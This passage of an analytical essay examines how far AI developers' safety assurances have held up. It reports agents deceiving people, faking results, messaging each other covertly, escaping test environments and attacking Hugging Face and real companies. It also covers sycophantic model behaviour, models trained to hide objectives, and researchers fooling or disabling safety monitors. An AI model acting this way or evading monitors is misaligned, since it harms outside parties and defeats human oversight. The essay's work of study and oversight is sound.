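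Short access may help create the shortage of testers, because testing organisations would find it hard to hire and train specialists for work that comes at short notice and lasts a few days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, also points out that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited access, Axios reported. A company could therefore increase the supply of testers by promising regular work, longer access and independence.

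### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

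In September, two months before the decision, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly. Ball describes two reasons he gave: AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic accepted a costly delay after his assessment of the risk changed, which is what one would expect if its leaders' beliefs had been limiting how cautious it was.

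Competition was still strong when Anthropic made this decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up almost half of a typical lead. The delay was also at least twice as long as the longest access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported giving an outside tester. So a company can sometimes delay that long despite competition, though it may find it easier to postpone the start of training than the release of a finished product that customers expect.

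Other things had changed besides Amodei's beliefs. More capable models may have made the next training run more dangerous. Staff had signed the July letter, and Coxon's resignation had drawn public attention to Anthropic. The company's shares had started trading 11 days before the announcement, and with $81 billion raised, it could withstand a delay. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious from outside.

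The delay is also only partly about checking, because a company can spend more on security and alignment without testing them more. Two other measures in the same essay are more closely related to checking. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, which could leave time for tests. It is also giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'.

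Amodei still believed that developers could control the risks. Ortutay quotes him as writing that "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He seems to have lost confidence in Anthropic's existing level of care but still to believe that more care would help. In Spinnewijn's terms, he became less optimistic about the baseline but stayed optimistic about control, and that combination should increase effort.

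### Measuring confidence and checking together

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire covers how companies test their models, but has no question about how likely their leaders think a serious flaw is. AIWI's staff survey does not measure testing. To find out whether confidence reduces checking, researchers would need data on both testing and confidence for the same decisions.

An independent research group could collect the evidence from several developers under a confidentiality agreement. The managers in charge of a release would each privately estimate the quantities in the checking formula, including the cost of another week's delay, before setting the testing budget. The researchers would then record the money, staff hours, computing power and days the company spent on testing, separating internal tests from outside ones.

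These records would show whether confident managers fund fewer checks, but not whether confidence is the reason. To find out, the researchers could vary when managers learn how well their tests work. They would give the testing team models with planted flaws and measure how many flaws the team catches. For a randomly chosen half of the budget decisions, managers would see the result before setting the budget. For the rest, they would see it just afterwards and could revise the budget before release, so that nobody released a model without knowing about a weakness in its tests.

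Comparing the two groups' first budgets would help to distinguish the explanations. Suppose managers think their tests catch 95% of serious flaws, but in the experiment they catch 50%. If misplaced confidence had been limiting outside checks, managers who saw the result first should buy more of them than the other group. If they lowered their estimate but kept the same budget, something other than confidence would be limiting it. The researchers could then see whether budgets changed when a rival announced a release date, when an insurer raised the price of covering harm to outsiders, or when more testers became available.

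There are too few frontier developers to assign whole companies to the two groups, but each release involves several decisions that could be assigned instead, such as how much to test for biological, hacking and misalignment risks. Five companies with four releases each and four risk areas per release would provide 80 decisions. If managers bought an extra round of testing in 20 of the 40 cases where they saw the result first and in 8 of the other 40, a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. Decisions within one company are related, however, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than if all 80 were independent. Researchers would also need to track each company's total spending on testing, because managers who learned of a weakness in one area might move testers from another.

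## How well have AI developers' own assurances held up?

AI developers often have to vouch for their own work. They decide that a model is ready for release, that a test is sealed off from the internet, or that they understand why something went wrong. Outsiders or events have since tested some of these assurances.

### The update that users liked too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

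OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had generally done well in automated evaluations before its release. It had also done well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

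The metrics were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It had also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it uses to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in those tests.

Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural flaw, and 80% of updates do well with users whether or not they have the flaw. An update that does well with users then still has a 10% chance of being flawed. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy has a 31% chance of being flawed. In this example, the testers' vague impression is better evidence about the flaw than the precise measurement of how users respond.

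OpenAI says it released the update because of positive signals from users, which suggests that it trusted its tests too much. Its account isn't conclusive, because a company explaining a mistake in public has little reason to mention commercial pressure.

The company noticed the problem within days by monitoring early use. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier. When millions of people use a model, a flaw that affects ordinary conversations shows up quickly, but a rare flaw could stay hidden for much longer.

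### What a rival and two governments found

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. It also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful.

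In the same exercise, Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models in simulated tests. This is fairly convincing support for OpenAI's view of o3, because a competitor has little reason to flatter OpenAI.

Government testers found flaws that the companies had missed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers also found a way round Anthropic's safeguards that was serious enough for the company to restructure them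 instead of fixing only that gap.

These findings show that the companies' own tests missed some flaws, but not that the companies believed the tests had caught everything. A developer that invites government testers to attack its product presumably expects them to find something. The flaws would be evidence of overconfidence only if the company had predicted that the testers would find little.

### METR's assessment of four companies

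In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which looked at how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how those models were used.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR found that they plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

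Some of the evidence on motive came from real incidents. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

METR also reported that one of its researchers, in a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors had not been reading the researcher's notes, although they would read an AI agent's reasoning. If they had read the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

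The evidence partly supports the companies' confidence. Their safeguards had real weaknesses but were probably good enough for the models of early 2026. That conclusion could go out of date quickly because it depends on agents writing down their reasoning and being worse than people at strategy and stealth.

METR relied on the companies' cooperation. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used publicly. Companies with more to hide might not have taken part.

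### Tests that were not sealed off

Developers test how well a model can hack by asking it to break into fictional targets and retrieve a piece of secret information. They usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from doing this, to measure the model's full ability. The safety of the test then depends largely on keeping the model away from real systems. Between July and September 2026, four companies disclosed that models had reached real systems during such tests.

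| Company | What it had believed | How it learned otherwise | When it went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its test environment kept agents off the open internet | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | 21 July |
| Anthropic | An outside tester's environment had no internet access | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Meta | The same | The tester told it | Early August |
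| Google | The same | The tester told it | 18 September |

#### OpenAI

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff had "tested and validated" the environment, but that agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. The testing could give little protection against such flaws.

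OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Agents later caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July. The leaders of the investigation did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. As at BP's Texas City refinery, some people had seen signs of danger that did not reach the people making the decisions.

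OpenAI already monitored agents' reasoning in most internal coding work and many training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But this incident may be easy for them to detect, because OpenAI had used hindsight from it to improve its monitoring. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities.

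Three researchers from the same two organisations had earlier investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The investigation supports much of OpenAI's explanation. In both accounts, many agents had impossible tasks and were trying to cheat, and they kept going partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. The accounts differ a little on motive. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents wanted the test's solutions, while the investigators thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

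The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove private information from their report, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

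The report does not examine OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier events in training, so it can't show whether the warning in May led to no action because people were overconfident, busy or unaware of it.

#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

At the other three companies, the connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out. All three had used hacking tests run by Irregular. An OpenAI model also reached outside systems during one of Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

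Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

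The first search missed some of the records. While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Irregular told Meta about the incident involving Meta's model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta blamed the model's internet access on an error by Irregular, The Star reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

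Each of these discoveries seems to have led to the next. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular notified its other customers. Without the attack on Hugging Face, they might all have kept believing that the tests were sealed off.

#### Why nobody checked the connection

Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also explains that such a test "may appear to be low-risk" because everything inside it is fictional. This is some of the best evidence from an AI company for the second link in the claim, that believing something is safe makes further checking seem less worthwhile. But Anthropic offered this explanation afterwards and did not say that anyone had rejected a check for this reason.

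Haste and confusion could also explain the failure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations. Some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so an open connection would not always have looked like a mistake. Each organisation may also have assumed the other had checked.

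The incidents were rare enough that reading a sample of the records would probably not have revealed them. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. Testing the connection directly would have been a much better check, because the connection could be open even in runs where the model never misused it.

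AISI, a government tester with no model to sell, misjudged what its agents would do in a similar incident, though it did not make the same mistake. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. AISI said that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they must not do with it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

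#### What the companies changed

OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning in all training and testing where its more capable models can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Irregular is reviewing more of its tests by hand and creating a team to challenge its assumptions about security. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to change the partner's procedures.

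### Anthropic's first explanation

In July, Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models' written reasoning often described the real internet as part of a simulation, which Anthropic thought was arguably a reasonable mistake. Anthropic changed its mind in September and now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly even when this could cause harm.

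Anthropic first said that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, but changed its view after testing that explanation. Researchers reran the models from different points in the incidents and altered the evidence the models saw. If the explanation were right, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped Claude Mythos 5. Those signs made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied on the model's statements to make such strong claims about what it believed.

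The reruns also undermined some good news. In the July account, the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism". But when researchers reran that incident, the model usually kept attacking, so the original result may just have been luck. People in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments similarly gave credit for luck.

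Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

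Google said its incidents caused no damage and did not count as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Gemini stopped after recognising that the systems belonged to real companies. Google may be right, but Anthropic was similarly reassured by a model that stopped, until it reran the incident. Google's conclusion would be more convincing if Gemini stopped reliably in repeated runs.

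Anthropic's reversal is evidence that its confidence in July was misplaced, but also that it was willing to correct its mistake. The company kept checking after it had a comfortable explanation, and published the less flattering result about six weeks later. It has also given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

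METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Counting such cases can't show whether developers' assurances usually fail, because nobody knows how many assurances the developers gave in the same period or how many were sound.

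Failures are also more likely than successes to become public. Suppose developers give 200 assurances and 20 are false. Half of the false ones are exposed, and outsiders publicly confirm five of the true ones. The public record then contains 10 failures and 5 confirmations, so two-thirds of the assurances in it are false, compared with 10% of all the assurances given. The same record could also arise if 100 of the 200 were false and only a tenth of those were exposed. The record can therefore make developers look much worse or much better than they are.

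It is also unclear how to count the cases. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved three companies but stemmed mostly from one tester's mistake. Counting them as three separate failures would exaggerate how often developers go wrong, but counting them as one would hide how many developers trusted the same test environment without checking it.

A single false assurance doesn't prove overconfidence, because the developer may have allowed for the chance of being wrong. Developers also usually use phrases such as "very low" or "highly isolated", which give no figure to compare with the results.

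A company could test its managers' confidence by collecting their predictions before each release. A useful public record would test every developer's assurances in the same way. Developers would register each important assurance in advance with a probability, such as "98% sure that agents in this test cannot reach the internet". Outsiders would then check a random sample, allow for problems their checks miss, and publish every result. They would also need to group failures with a common cause.

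A record of assurances would have to be fairly large to show whether developers were overconfident. If outsiders checked 20 independent assurances and found two false, the underlying rate of false assurances could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If they checked 100 and found ten false, the range would be about 5% to 18%, and developers who had claimed to be 98% sure each time would clearly have been overconfident.

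## What can a company do to correct its own view of its safety?

### Scoring predictions

An AI company that collects its managers' predictions before each release can score them once the results are in. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) used to compare forecasters in four tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The score is calculated by squaring the gap between each possible outcome's forecast probability and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), then adding up the squares. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that was certain and wrong.

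Suppose a manager gives red-teamers a 5% chance of getting past a filter. If they succeed, the score is (0.05 − 1)² + (0.95 − 0)², or 1.805. If they fail, it is 0.005. The table shows average scores for the earlier example, in which four of 20 predicted events happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident manager | 5% every time | 0.365 |
| Well-calibrated tester | 20% every time | 0.320 |
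| Tester who can also tell risky cases from safe ones | 50% for eight events, including the four that happen, and 1% for the rest | 0.200 |

Calibration alone improves the score only slightly here, so the company should also check how often the predicted events happen. The Brier score is also nearly useless for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and a manager predicts 0.01%, the error adds only 0.0002 to the score on average. The company will learn more from predictions about fairly common events, such as an outside team getting past a safeguard.

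Training can improve forecasts somewhat. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of less than an hour on skills such as using base rates and averaging independent evidence. The trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained forecasters. But all of them were volunteers predicting world events, and they had no reason to defend a particular answer.

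The effect of feedback on overconfidence seems to depend on the task. *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance* found that underconfidence was more common than overconfidence among people who had incentives to forecast accurately and chances to learn. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* found that training improved calibration in a laboratory task. But *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 69 doctors, found that those who received feedback were not significantly better calibrated than the rest. When their diagnoses were right, they were even more underconfident.

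Chess players get better feedback than most professionals, because every tournament game affects a public rating. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 of them, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. On average, they thought they were 89 points better than their ratings, which amounts to expecting to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players reached the rating they claimed within a year. The lowest-rated players overrated themselves most, while the top players were well calibrated. Managers judging their own company's safeguards are probably more like these chess players than like people forecasting foreign elections.

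A company can correct for its managers' overconfidence without persuading them that they are overconfident. If events they gave a 5% chance have happened 20% of the time, it can treat their 5% as 20% when deciding how much to test. Biased forecasts can still be informative. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 predictions of research results and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large.

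Pooling the views of many employees may not remove the bias. Google once ran internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and the prices served as forecasts. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that these markets were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's share price was rising. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar trades. An AI company's staff might likewise become more confident in a model's safety after a successful launch unrelated to safety.

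Management may also ignore the forecasts. Employees who discussed a later Google prediction market with Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. A company could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what it will do if its managers' forecasts turn out to be badly wrong. For example, it could commit to an extra round of outside testing for the next release if, across 20 forecasts, the number of flaws found is more than twice what managers predicted. A confident management might well accept such a rule, because it would not expect to need the extra testing.

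### Planting flaws

Forecasts can show that managers expect too few flaws, but not how many flaws the tests miss. To estimate that, a company can plant flaws and count how many the testers find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%, along with nine real ones. If real flaws are just as easy to find, those nine are also about 60% of the total, so there are about 15 real flaws and about six are still undiscovered.

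This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real flaws undiscovered. The assumption that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones matters even more. If they are half as easy to find, there are about 30 real flaws, and 21 are still undiscovered.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Teams of researchers who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but with only four attempts, the detection rate could be anything from about 19% to 99%.

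Repeating the exercise with people is difficult because auditors can't take part again once they know the answer, and recruiting enough experts for good statistics is almost impossible, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, though Anthropic had also used the exercise to develop the agents, which may have inflated the result. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

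Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them and others by training on conversations that demonstrated them. They also used two methods to teach the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses. Averaged across its tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

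The way a company plants flaws could therefore greatly change its estimate of how many real ones its testers have missed. If they had found nine real flaws, a detection rate of 51.3% would imply that about nine remained, and a rate of 22.2% would imply about 32. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing auditing tools on only one kind of model risks "building false confidence". They also think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training.

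Auditors sometimes failed even when they had the evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some auditors had summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy.

Planted flaws may help a company measure how good its testers are without making the testers less overconfident. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested a similar idea with students acting as fingerprint examiners. Some compared a crime-scene print with a suspect's print. Others compared it with the suspect's print and three from people known to be innocent, and learned of their mistake whenever they picked one of those three. The students who received this feedback were more overconfident when they declared a match, probably because choosing among four prints is harder. But the method exposed many errors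 that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and it made a match with the suspect more reliable evidence.

Confident managers have little reason to refuse a test they expect their staff to pass. The bigger danger is that they will make the test too easy. If the people who design a company's evaluations also plant the flaws, they will tend to plant the kinds they already know how to look for. Someone else should choose the flaws and include some that resemble past surprises.

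### Imagining failure

In a premortem, a leader asks the team to imagine that its project has already failed spectacularly and to explain why. *The premortem*, by Collins, describes this method, which the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. Everyone writes down possible reasons, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness, then they take turns reading them out. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan. An AI company might ask its staff to imagine that, six months after release, criminals have used the model to shut down a hospital.

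The method makes it easier to raise awkward points. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that it would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would solve the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

Collins calls the academic evidence on premortems thin. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in an experiment where 53 students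 assessed a plan for responding to a security breach. In a second experiment, groups that did a premortem together lost no more confidence than people who did one alone.

These experiments measured how confident people were, but not whether they were right. A method that makes everyone less confident will help an overconfident team and mislead one whose confidence is justified. The recovery in confidence is also a concern, because a team could finish a premortem reassured by weak solutions.

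A study by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to what an AI company needs. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams, some using a premortem and others brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert raters judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at identifying the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. Outside the laboratory, EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and praised the technique for bringing out risks.

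*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, in which people predicted sports results or their own success at health goals and word puzzles. Premortems reduced their confidence, but also made them more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem did no more to improve their results than people who did not. This suggests that lowering AI developers' confidence does not necessarily lead them to check more. An AI team might attribute the hospital attack to unusually skilled criminals and never mention a test it had skipped.

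A company running a premortem could ask for causes of failure within its control, and for a test that would detect each one. It would also need to keep a record, which managers may resist. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems on government strategy "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record", partly because they feared leaks. AI companies that face lawsuits have a similar reason to write nothing down. A list of the tests would be less embarrassing than a transcript, and would still let the board check whether anyone had run them.

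### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case usually ends with an unqualified claim, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explores how to estimate the probability that such a claim is true. The developer breaks the argument into parts, estimates the probability that each is sound, and combines the estimates, either by multiplying them or by adding up the probabilities that each part is unsound.

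The paper applies this to a small piece of an argument that a model is not capable enough to help hackers. This piece has seven parts, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If it were only 95% confident in each part, its confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. A full safety case has many more parts.

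This calculation can usefully surprise managers who find every step of an argument convincing and have not noticed how the doubts add up. But it assumes that the steps are independent. Confidence could also be higher if several different lines of argument supported the same claim.

The main objection is that the result is only as good as the estimates that go into it. An overconfident team could put 99.9% on each of the seven parts and get 99.3% for the conclusion, which would then look carefully derived. Checking such numbers against experience would take a very long time, because a developer would need about 430 comparable claims without a single failure to show, at the usual 5% threshold, that fewer than 0.7% of such claims fail.

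People's estimates are also hard to reproduce, so the paper proposes using language models to simulate a panel of experts. The models' answers would be easier to repeat and inspect, but similar models could make the same mistake every time.

The process of assigning probabilities may be more useful than the resulting number, because it forces a developer to identify its weakest assumptions. The paper suggests ranking doubts by factors such as how likely they are to be right, how much they would change the conclusion and how much work it would take to settle them. It also recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

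A confident management might readily adopt numerical estimates of confidence in its safety claims, because it would expect them to be high. If they came out low, management could weaken the claim. For example, "the model poses no cyber risk" might become "the chance of more than $10 billion in damage is below 1%". The second claim better reflects the uncertainty, but a company that changes its claim after seeing the estimates can nearly always reach the confidence it wants. The board could prevent this by setting both the claim and the required confidence before the estimates are made.

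### Reporting near misses and disagreeing formally

Forecasts and safety cases cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Staff may come across other dangers by accident but not report them, as at BP's Texas City refinery. Or the people making decisions may not learn how serious the dangers are, as at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

A near-miss procedure would list in advance what staff must report, such as any agent that reaches the internet without permission, and name someone outside the team to decide when work can resume. That person should ask what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed too, because people in near-miss experiments tended to treat a lucky escape as a success.

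Managers could easily misread the number of reports. Suppose a company has 50 near misses in a year and staff report 10 of them. The next year it has 40, but staff trust the procedure more and report 30. Reports have tripled although the company has become safer. Managers who want a low number may discourage reporting without meaning to, especially if bonuses depend on that number.

Employees also need a way to disagree with a decision. A company could give testers the right to object to a release in writing, require management to reply before the release, and send the objection and the reply to the board. It should set up this process before any bad news arrives, as Bénabou advised.

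Most objections could still turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, the testers who felt uneasy about some model updates would object to about 20 of every 100, and only six of those 20 would be flawed. Managers who remember the other 14 may stop listening. An objection should therefore automatically lead to a further test, which is a much smaller burden than blocking the release.

The evidence for these proposals comes mostly from past failures, which show what can happen without such procedures but not how well the procedures would work in an AI company. The procedures could also fail if employees are afraid to use them. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while a research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer would need a way to report the concern to someone the research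 lead's bosses don't control.

### An auditor who works for the board

Schuett suggests that this person could be an internal auditor, who would answer to the board instead of senior management, although internal auditors don't typically handle such complaints. Because internal auditors still work for the company, an employee could show them confidential information that would be dangerous to publish.

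Internal audit's main job is to tell the board how far to trust what management says. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In the three-line structure Schuett describes, the teams that build and release products are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. The second line, which includes risk specialists, helps and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that an AI model's risk is low, and the head of internal audit might add that the method behind that estimate is flawed.

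At an AI company, auditors could look for dangers that the evaluations don't cover and sit in when staff discuss worrying results. They could try to predict later test results from early ones, to learn how much the tests reveal. They could also interview staff to find out whether the company is serving the purpose of its safety policy or only meeting the formal requirements. If the auditors planted the flaws and kept the record of managers' forecasts, managers would find it harder to choose easy tests or forget bad predictions.

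The evidence on internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Before the Texas City explosion, BP's internal auditors reported several weaknesses, but its head of refining chose to focus on only one of them.

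Schuett describes several ways an internal audit function could fail. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, and no established method exists for auditing a frontier developer. Audits also cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. But haste can also be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

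No frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. Executives who trust their own risk management may see no need for one, particularly if neither the law nor investors demand it. The board could insist on one, since the auditors would work for the board, but it may not be strong enough to act on what it learns. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them and lied to them. After protests inside and outside the company, he returned and several directors had to resign. Internal auditors could have given the directors their own evidence about what management was doing, though Schuett says it is hard to tell whether that would have changed anything.

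## When does outside auditing work, and when does it fail?

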